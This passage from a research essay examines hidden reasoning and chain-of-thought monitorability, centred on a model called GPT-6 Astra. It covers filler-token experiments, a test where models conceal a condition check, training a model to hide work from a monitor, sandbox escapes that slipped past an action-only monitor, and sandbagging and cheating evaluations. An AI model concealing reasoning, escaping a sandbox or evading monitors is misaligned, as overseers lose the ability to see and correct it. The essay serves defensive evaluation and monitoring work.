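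draganover collected evidence from several sources and found a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and the no-CoT ability of the finished models. A correlation of this kind can't show which ingredient is responsible, because a model with lower perplexity often also has more parameters, more training data and sometimes more layers. Some of what looks like an effect of better pretraining may really be an effect of depth.

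Developers could still use perplexity to anticipate a jump in hidden reasoning before a model is ready to release, because they know a base model's perplexity before they finish the later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI published its internal perplexity figures in late November and how Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. draganover wants every frontier lab to publish how its perplexity figures relate to its no-CoT time horizons.

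### The dispute over Astra's architecture

The other possible explanation for Astra's jump is that the model has more depth. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer, in part of Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

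That reply nearly confirms the report, but it is Kahn's paraphrase. In the direct quotes, Pachocki said OpenAI cares about monitoring chains of thought and has worked to preserve it. He promised more details of the architecture later. He also said monitoring might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", which fits the perplexity result his team published two months later.

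Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other critics told Kahn they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because if looping became normal, other companies might extend it until none of a model's reasoning was readable.

Nobody disputes that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted by the news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability from earlier models. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying and wrote that this kind of monitoring had "no good substitute now". Pachocki and Korbak co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitorability, which, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, recommended that developers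 evaluate and report monitorability.

Part of the decrease could come from Astra writing less. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But in the system card's comparison at similar output lengths, Astra is still significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. So Astra's text also seems to reveal less per word.

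### Depth, pretraining and prompt text

Prompt text is the easiest of the three influences to isolate, because researchers can test the same model with and without it. It raised Astra's score by about 12 points on competition maths and by four or less on most of the other tasks.

The effects of depth and pretraining are much harder for outsiders to separate, since both may have changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 solved 17% of Greenblatt's competition problems immediately, while Astra solved 77% of what appears to be nearly the same set. Doubling the depth alone is unlikely to produce such a difference. Extra depth could still have contributed to the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra, particularly if GPT-5.5 was shallower than GPT-4. Astra's perfect score on the chained lookups is also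 what one would expect from a deeper model, but a model of the same depth might manage longer chains if better training taught it to use fewer layers for each lookup.

OpenAI could settle this by training two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and testing both with and without filler. The gains from loops and filler may not simply add up. In theory, padding gives a model more room to compute, loops give it more rounds of computation, and some problems need both, so a looped model might gain more from the same 500 numbers than an ordinary one. Astra's large gain from filler would be consistent with this, but also with Astra having just learned to use the extra positions better.

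### A second condition to satisfy unseen

A model that can compute without writing out its steps might use that ability for something other than the task it was given. Baherwani and colleagues tested a simple case of this with Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The user asked for the product of two four-digit numbers, and the system prompt instructed the model to reply "N/A" instead if the product x met a certain condition.

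The test used three conditions of increasing difficulty. For example, 1,237 × 4,583 = 5,669,171. This product meets the first condition because it is odd, and the second because it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The third requires four times the product to leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Here the remainder is 2, so under that condition the model should give the product. The model must choose between "N/A" and a number before it writes any digits, so it can't check the condition against its own answer.

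The table shows how often each model correctly replied "N/A" when the condition held. The filler was a count from 1 to 100.

| Condition | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is odd | 33.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| x leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| 4x leaves 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

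Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on the easiest condition, and its multiplication was as accurate as usual. Its gains on the harder conditions weren't significant. Qwen3-235B improved far more on the first two conditions, but its multiplication became much less accurate. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that it found a shortcut for the condition that made it worse at its main task. The scores in the table count only the problems where "N/A" was correct, so a model that started writing "N/A" too often would also score well.

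The easiest condition requires very little hidden work. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model can check their last digits instead of multiplying. This should be trivial for a strong model, so 33.5% is surprisingly low. Opus 4.5 may often have ignored the rule rather than miscalculated. If so, the filler may have helped it follow an instruction more than it helped with arithmetic. Success in the third condition would have been better evidence of substantial hidden calculation, but Opus 4.5 almost never succeeded there.

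Anyone who could read the prompt could see the goal. The rule was in the system prompt and "N/A" was in the output, so only the check in between was hidden. Baherwani and colleagues say they demonstrated a capability and don't claim that filler lets a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

The researchers also tried to train Qwen3-235B to hide work on one problem inside its written reasoning about another. The model wrote out reasoning for each of two school maths questions, and its reward depended on getting the second one right. In one version, a monitor lowered the reward if the first piece of reasoning contained anything relevant to the second question. The model reached 96.5% accuracy, but replacing the whole first piece with one random token didn't reduce this, so that reasoning can't have held any hidden work. In every version, the model found an easier way to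 raise its reward. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model could still reason openly about the second question and had little need to hide anything.

### Do hard tasks still force a model to write?

The main reply to worries about hidden reasoning is the position paper's argument that hard tasks force a model to write readable steps. Korbak made the same argument in a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

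METR (2025), an AI evaluation group, describes a 2025 experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues in which a model had to solve a difficult science question from the GPQA benchmark while making its written reasoning appear to be about a different subject. A second model judged whether the text contained reasoning about the real subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't fool the second model without a significant loss of accuracy. In a follow-up study, METR extended the experiment to Claude and GPT models, which also struggled.

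The experiment depends on the questions being too hard to answer without a chain of thought, but Astra can now answer many of them without one. It correctly answers 89% of GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the benchmark, with no written reasoning, though it may have memorized some of the answers because GPQA is an old public benchmark. Astra could therefore write about any subject and still get most of the answers right. The 2025 result was good evidence about the models of the time, but repeating the experiment with Astra would require much harder questions.

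The underlying argument still holds, though with a higher threshold, because a 40-minute horizon leaves out work that takes a skilled person days. The UK institute's own tests support this. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal, according to 凤凰网. It sees no sign that the trend towards less monitorable models will reverse by itself.

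People disagree about how much harm a model could do with reasoning that stays under the threshold. One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* argued that four minutes of thought is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if AI companies are moderately competent. Both could be right, since forming an intention takes much less reasoning than carrying out a complicated plan.

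The first commenter added that an agent can repeat its hidden thinking any number of times during a long task. But if a standard transformer can solve ten 40-minute problems this way, that doesn't mean it can solve one 400-minute problem. To build one hidden result on another, the agent has to put something into its messages, notes or actions, where a monitor could see it. A looped model with the kind of shared cache that MBaert describes would not have this limit, so the missing details of Astra's architecture matter more than its number of layers.

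## How evaluators and monitors can treat neutral context

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI organizes Astra's cache, but anyone who tests a model or runs it in a product can record its input text. Evaluators can vary that text to find out how much a model can do without writing anything down. Monitors, who oversee models in use, have the harder job of deciding whether irrelevant text gave the model room for work they should know about.

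### Who supplied the text

A developer writes the system prompt and any standard text that the software adds after the user's message. This text is the easiest to deal with because it is the same in every conversation and the developer can measure its effect before release. If a product puts 400 tokens of formatting rules below every question, a no-CoT test that leaves them out measures a situation that never occurs in the product.

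Users write different text every time, so nobody can test it in advance. A user who adds counting numbers on purpose probably wants a better answer, and asking the model to reason in writing would usually be an easier way to get one. Filler would appeal to a malicious user mainly where a monitor reads the chain of thought and would block the request. Even then, the monitor can read the request in the prompt.

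Fetched pages come from third parties and usually come after the task in the context. Developers already defend against prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model withstood 99.79% of such attacks in an automated test, up from 96.23%. These defences don't address a page of cookie notices, which contains no instructions, but whoever wrote the page can't choose what the model computes while reading it. Third-party padding is therefore a threat only if the model already has something to hide, or if the page also contains a successful injection.

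Filler that the model writes itself appears in its output, where a monitor can look for it. The model controls how much it writes, and training could unintentionally reward the habit. Some self-written text is harder to recognize. For example, an agent can write a long file, do something else and then read the file back, and a simple log would record the contents as a tool result. An overseer therefore needs to know where each passage came from as well as its wording.

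### A protocol for no-CoT tests

Published filler studies already use most of the steps below, though rarely all of them together.

1. **Record the whole prompt.** The record should give the number of tokens before and after the question and the source of each part. Filler studies describe their own artificial prompts this way. Doing the same for ordinary benchmarks and agent tests is a proposal.
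2. **Run the bare questions twice.** The first run gives the baseline that every filler study uses. The second, which is a proposal, shows how many answers change by chance when the prompt stays the same.
3. **Add several fillers at several lengths.** Greenblatt, Brauer and colleagues, and Baherwani and colleagues all did this, and the researchers behind *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tried five lengths of one filler. A single filler isn't enough, because the ranking of fillers can reverse when the prompt gains solved examples.
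4. **Repeat the question.** Greenblatt did this for all 17 models. The Astra researchers didn't.
5. **Put text of the same length before the question.** This is the control for gains that don't come from work on the question. Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues both used it, but the Astra test lacks it.
6. **Count format failures separately.** These include refusals, answers the software can't read and replies that contain written reasoning. Discarding them can leave an easier set of questions, which roughly doubled one of Baherwani and colleagues' apparent gains. With a closed model, evaluators should also check the count of hidden reasoning tokens, which was zero in all 71,000 of the Astra samples.
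7. **Compare the answers question by question.** Greenblatt and the Astra researchers did this.

When evaluators try many fillers, the best one will look good partly by luck. If 17 fillers all have no effect and each measurement has an independent random error of about 1.3 points, the best of them will still seem to add about 2.3 points on average.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for a similar problem. OpenAI runs each test problem 30 times with a change to the prompt and 30 times without it, and wants to keep only the problems where the change had an effect. When there is no real effect, about half the problems will appear to show a positive one by chance. Keeping only the large effects removes many of these false positives, but it exaggerates the effects that remain, because problems whose measured effect was inflated by chance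 are more likely to be kept.

Their solution is to split the samples at random, using 60% (18 per condition) to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 12 to measure it. This changed OpenAI's reading of one of its own results. In a test of whether models underperform on purpose, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run, but most of the problems behind the apparent fall reflected noise rather than deliberate underperformance.

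An evaluator could treat filler in the same way, by choosing the best filler on half the questions and reporting its gain on the other half. The only drawback of this proposal is a smaller sample.

### A made-up example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions immediately, first bare and then with filler. These numbers are invented.

| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler | Total |
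|---|---|---|---|
| Right without filler | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| Wrong without filler | 120 | 430 | 550 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

Filler turned 120 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 60 questions, or 6 points. McNemar's test checks whether that could be luck. It ignores the 820 questions where nothing changed. If filler made no difference, the 180 changes should split about evenly, with 90 in each direction. The statistic measures how far they are from an even split:

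(120 − 60)² / (120 + 60) = 3,600 / 180 = 20

A value of 20 or more would occur by chance about eight times in a million. An evaluator who compared only the averages, 45% and 51%, as if they came from separate sets of questions, would get a probability of about seven in a thousand. That calculation allows for one set being easier, which can't happen when both runs use the same questions.

The averages also hide most of the changes, since they differ by 60 questions while 180 answers changed between the two prompts. The model got 570 questions right in at least one run, so the share it can answer across the two prompts is closer to 57% than to 51%. Some of the changes may be random, which is why the bare questions are run twice. If the two bare runs differed on 100 questions, more than half of the 180 changes could be ordinary variation.

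McNemar's test can also miss changes that cancel out. If filler had corrected 90 answers and made 90 others wrong, the statistic would be zero, although 18% of the answers had changed. DeepSeek V3's results on two-fact questions were fairly close to this. An evaluator therefore has to look at which questions changed. A filler that helps with chemistry and hurts with geometry may leave the average the same, but the improvement in chemistry would matter to someone worried about chemical weapons.

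The Astra researchers used a related method called a paired bootstrap. They drew 2,000 random sets of questions, allowing repeats within a set, and compared the scores with and without filler on each set. For Astra's 12.4-point gain on competition maths, this gave a 95% interval from 10.0 to 14.6. On a benchmark about spotting poisoned training data, a count to 10 gave a gain of 5.6 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 16.7. That benchmark has only 36 questions, so each one is worth almost three points and the result provides very little evidence.

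### Safety arguments that rest on a bare score

Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks force a model to write readable steps. Developers apply this argument to a particular model and task when they use no-CoT results to support the claim that the model can't do the task without writing down its steps.

Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in the Astra system card, where it says it found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text and concludes that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

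The range of those lower reasoning tasks depends on the no-CoT ceiling, and tests can underestimate that ceiling if they use bare questions, without filler or repetition. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute measured the model's no-CoT horizon on maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's description of this test doesn't mention filler or repeated questions, so the figure may be too low. It may also be too high, because the card reports that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

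A small gain in accuracy can mean a large gain in horizon. In the curve that the Astra researchers fitted, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time t are (h/t)^s, where h is the horizon. If filler multiplies the odds by r at every task length, then

new horizon = h × r^(1/s)

The fit that gave Astra a 19-minute horizon has a slope of s = 0.55. At that slope, a rise in accuracy from 45% to 51%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.27, would make the horizon about one and a half times as long. Astra's gain on competition maths multiplied its odds by 2.5, which by the same formula would make its horizon about five times as long.

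The factor of five is probably much too high for Astra in general, because the slope comes from a mixture of benchmarks and filler helped far less on most of the others. But under the formula even a few points matter, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model that becomes slightly more reliable at every length therefore reaches its 50% mark on considerably longer tasks.

A safety argument should therefore use the highest no-CoT score that the protocol produces, with the bare score reported beside it. Even the highest score may understate what the model can do, since some untested text might help more. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in the system card, where it writes that its evaluations of dangerous capabilities "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", because different prompting or further training could bring out more. Showing that a model can't do something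 requires an upper bound, which no-CoT tests can't provide, with or without filler.

### Keeping the text or cutting it

The easiest precaution for a monitor is to keep the full context in the log, including the parts that look irrelevant. A context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 400 kilobytes as text. The KV cache for the same context would take about 30 GiB in the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, but a developer doesn't need to store it, because the vectors at each position depend only on the text and the weights. A developer who keeps both can recompute the vectors later, apart from small rounding differences, and an investigator could then examine the filler positions after an incident. The main drawbacks are reduced privacy for users and the computing power needed to have another model read everything. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers and says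 this takes significant compute.

*Monitoring Monitorability* provides some evidence that monitors do better when given more of a model's output. It scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors with access to only the model's actions and final answers did moderately well. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better, and those given all the output did best.

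The UK institute's sandbox tests show that a monitor can miss escapes when it sees only a model's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting such a monitor, according to 凤凰网. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

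Even a complete log can't show what the model computed, and outside monitors may not get one. When the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning that customers normally receive were missing.

Trimming goes further and removes irrelevant text that comes after the task. For example, software could cut the menus from a fetched page before the agent reads it. Developers have other reasons to do this, since irrelevant text often lowers accuracy and costs money to process. But the software, or a second model, has to decide what is irrelevant and will sometimes get it wrong. If a page mentions a delivery surcharge only in its footer, trimming the footer could lead an agent to choose the wrong supplier.

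The evidence for trimming as a safeguard is indirect, because it comes from experiments that add filler to artificial prompts. In those experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 got most of its benefit from filler as short as a count to 30, so cutting a page from 3,000 tokens to 200 might leave most of the hidden room in place. Another approach is to move the task below the retrieved text, so that the model has no text after the task to use. That works for a single question about a few documents, but an agent that takes 50 steps has to know its task from the start.

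### Flagging empty output

Software can easily detect the crudest filler in a model's own output. A hundred repetitions of "pause" compress to almost nothing, and each is almost perfectly predictable from the text before it. A monitor could flag any long run of such text that comes just before an answer or an action. These runs are worth flagging because this kind of filler helps some models, including Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.5.

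Flagging repetitive text would raise false alarms, because code, tables and legal boilerplate are also repetitive. Unusual text isn't a reliable signal either. The UK institute found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more phrases of unclear meaning than earlier models. A model could also fill the same positions with a polite summary of the user's request. No simple filter would catch that summary, and it might be innocent.

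Training a model to avoid the flag would be counterproductive, because the model might learn to write filler that looks meaningful and is harder to detect. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on chains of thought for similar reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows for exceptions in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), noting that process supervision, which rewards a model for its individual reasoning steps, might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. Training against a flag for empty text offers no comparable benefit, so developers should use the flag only to detect filler.

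A monitor that sees suspicious filler could also question the model about it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking models follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply, substantially improved monitoring in many of its tests. Those tests weren't about filler. A model may be unable to report what it computed while counting to 100, or may lie if it has something to hide.

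### Reading internal states

Decoding the filler positions is the only option here that could show what the model was working on. Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden values in 82–94% of cases, on tasks where they knew what kind of value to look for. Applying their procedure to a 3,000-token web page would mean reading about 630 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. A developer could do this for a suspicious case but probably not for every request.

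Linear probes need much less compute, since each one only calculates a weighted sum. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) reports that some production systems are starting to use them, while more advanced methods of reading internal states aren't yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. A probe has to be trained on labelled examples of what it should detect. Developers can collect examples of requests about explosives, but it's much less clear what examples they would use to detect that a model is working on something other than its task.

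With closed models, a regulator or customer would have to negotiate access or rely on the developer to run the tests and publish the results.

### Limiting depth by design

Developers can also limit how much hidden serial reasoning a model can do, whatever text it receives. Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to track and report opaque serial depth for this purpose. This measure is available before training and does not depend on prompts, so choosing different test questions cannot change it. The researchers present it as a complement to no-CoT tests and direct measurements of monitorability, which both depend on the tasks and prompts used.

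A depth limit helps with neutral context mainly by ruling out designs like the one MBaert describes, where every extra token on a long web page would add serial steps.

The limit doesn't restrict width, so it wouldn't have prevented DeepSeek V3's gain from filler on systems of equations. It could also put developers at a serious disadvantage if deeper or recurrent designs turn out to be more capable for the same money. Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers could get around the limit by training a shallow model on a deep model's outputs, which could give it skills it couldn't have developed itself. They suggest that companies disclose when they train models this way.

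Some developers could get a similar benefit by choosing a smaller model. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more compute in total. Anthropic's small Haiku models also gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests. Developers can't make this switch for tasks that only the largest models can do.

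### What the UK institute and OpenAI measure

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and "other available evidence", which is broad enough to include prompt text. The institute's four tests of Astra concentrated on what the model produces. They measured its no-CoT horizon, how well it can keep its written reasoning within set limits (it did so in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol), how readable that reasoning is, and whether customers receive summaries of it. None of these tests, as the system card describes them, varies the irrelevant text in the prompt. The institute also didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

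*Loss of Oversight*, the institute's May 2026 report, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than 20 ways oversight could weaken. The main areas in Taylor's summary include chains of thought, monitoring of actions, models that behave differently when tested, and new memory designs, but not neutral context. In December, Taylor and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their follow-up report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The abstract doesn't mention prompt text either.

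OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* includes evaluations that vary the prompt with hints and instructions, but none of the environments it lists is a filler test. In one evaluation, the model takes a cybersecurity test, either normally or after a warning that OpenAI won't deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge. If the warning makes the model get more answers wrong, the monitor should find evidence in the model's reasoning that it was underperforming on purpose. The paper also has tests where any correct solution must use one of a few known theorems, and tests where success proves that the model cheated, such as passing the checks on an impossible coding task.

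The cybersecurity design depends on the model reasoning about any change to the prompt that alters its behaviour. Filler is an exception, because a row of dots can change an answer without giving the model anything to write about. A monitor reading the chain of thought should therefore do no better than chance at telling which answers depended on the dots. The design could still be useful for monitors that read internal states, since OpenAI's researchers say their tests also work for these. A developer could add filler as the change and check whether a probe detects its influence. Because Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code, outsiders could try this on open-weight models.

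The Frontier Model Forum recommends that the industry invest in research on chain-of-thought monitorability and develop standards. A standard for no-CoT tests could include a filler condition fairly easily, since adding one requires no new questions.

### Is the effect too small to matter?

An evaluator with limited time could reasonably object to all this, because many models gain nothing from filler and the step from GPT-5.5 to Astra mattered far more than filler did. On this view, evaluators should spend their effort on the next model and ignore filler.

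The objection isn't strong, because the tests are inexpensive. A count to 100 takes about 200 tokens. Including it in the question and in each of 10 solved examples adds about 2,200 tokens per question, or 2.2 million for a test of 1,000 questions, and the model still writes only a few tokens per answer. Larger comparisons can become expensive, and the Astra researchers ran out of credits before they finished the longest filler runs on two benchmarks. But testing one filler at two lengths on one benchmark would be enough to show whether a new model deserves a closer look.

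Small average effects also matter more when a decision depends on a threshold. A developer who argues that a task is safely beyond a model's no-CoT horizon needs to know whether the margin is a factor of ten or a factor of two, because filler could erase a twofold margin. Astra gained more from filler on maths than Opus 4.5 did, so null results on earlier models are a poor guide to future ones.

The objection is stronger against measures that affect every request. Trimming can remove something the agent needs, and reading internal states takes computing power that could go to other safeguards. Baherwani and colleagues came closest to showing filler used for a hidden purpose, but their hidden condition was written in the prompt, where any monitor could read it. Until a test shows a model using ordinary text to hide something that a monitor would otherwise catch, it makes sense to keep the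 full log and reserve trimming and reading internal states for models that gain a lot from filler.
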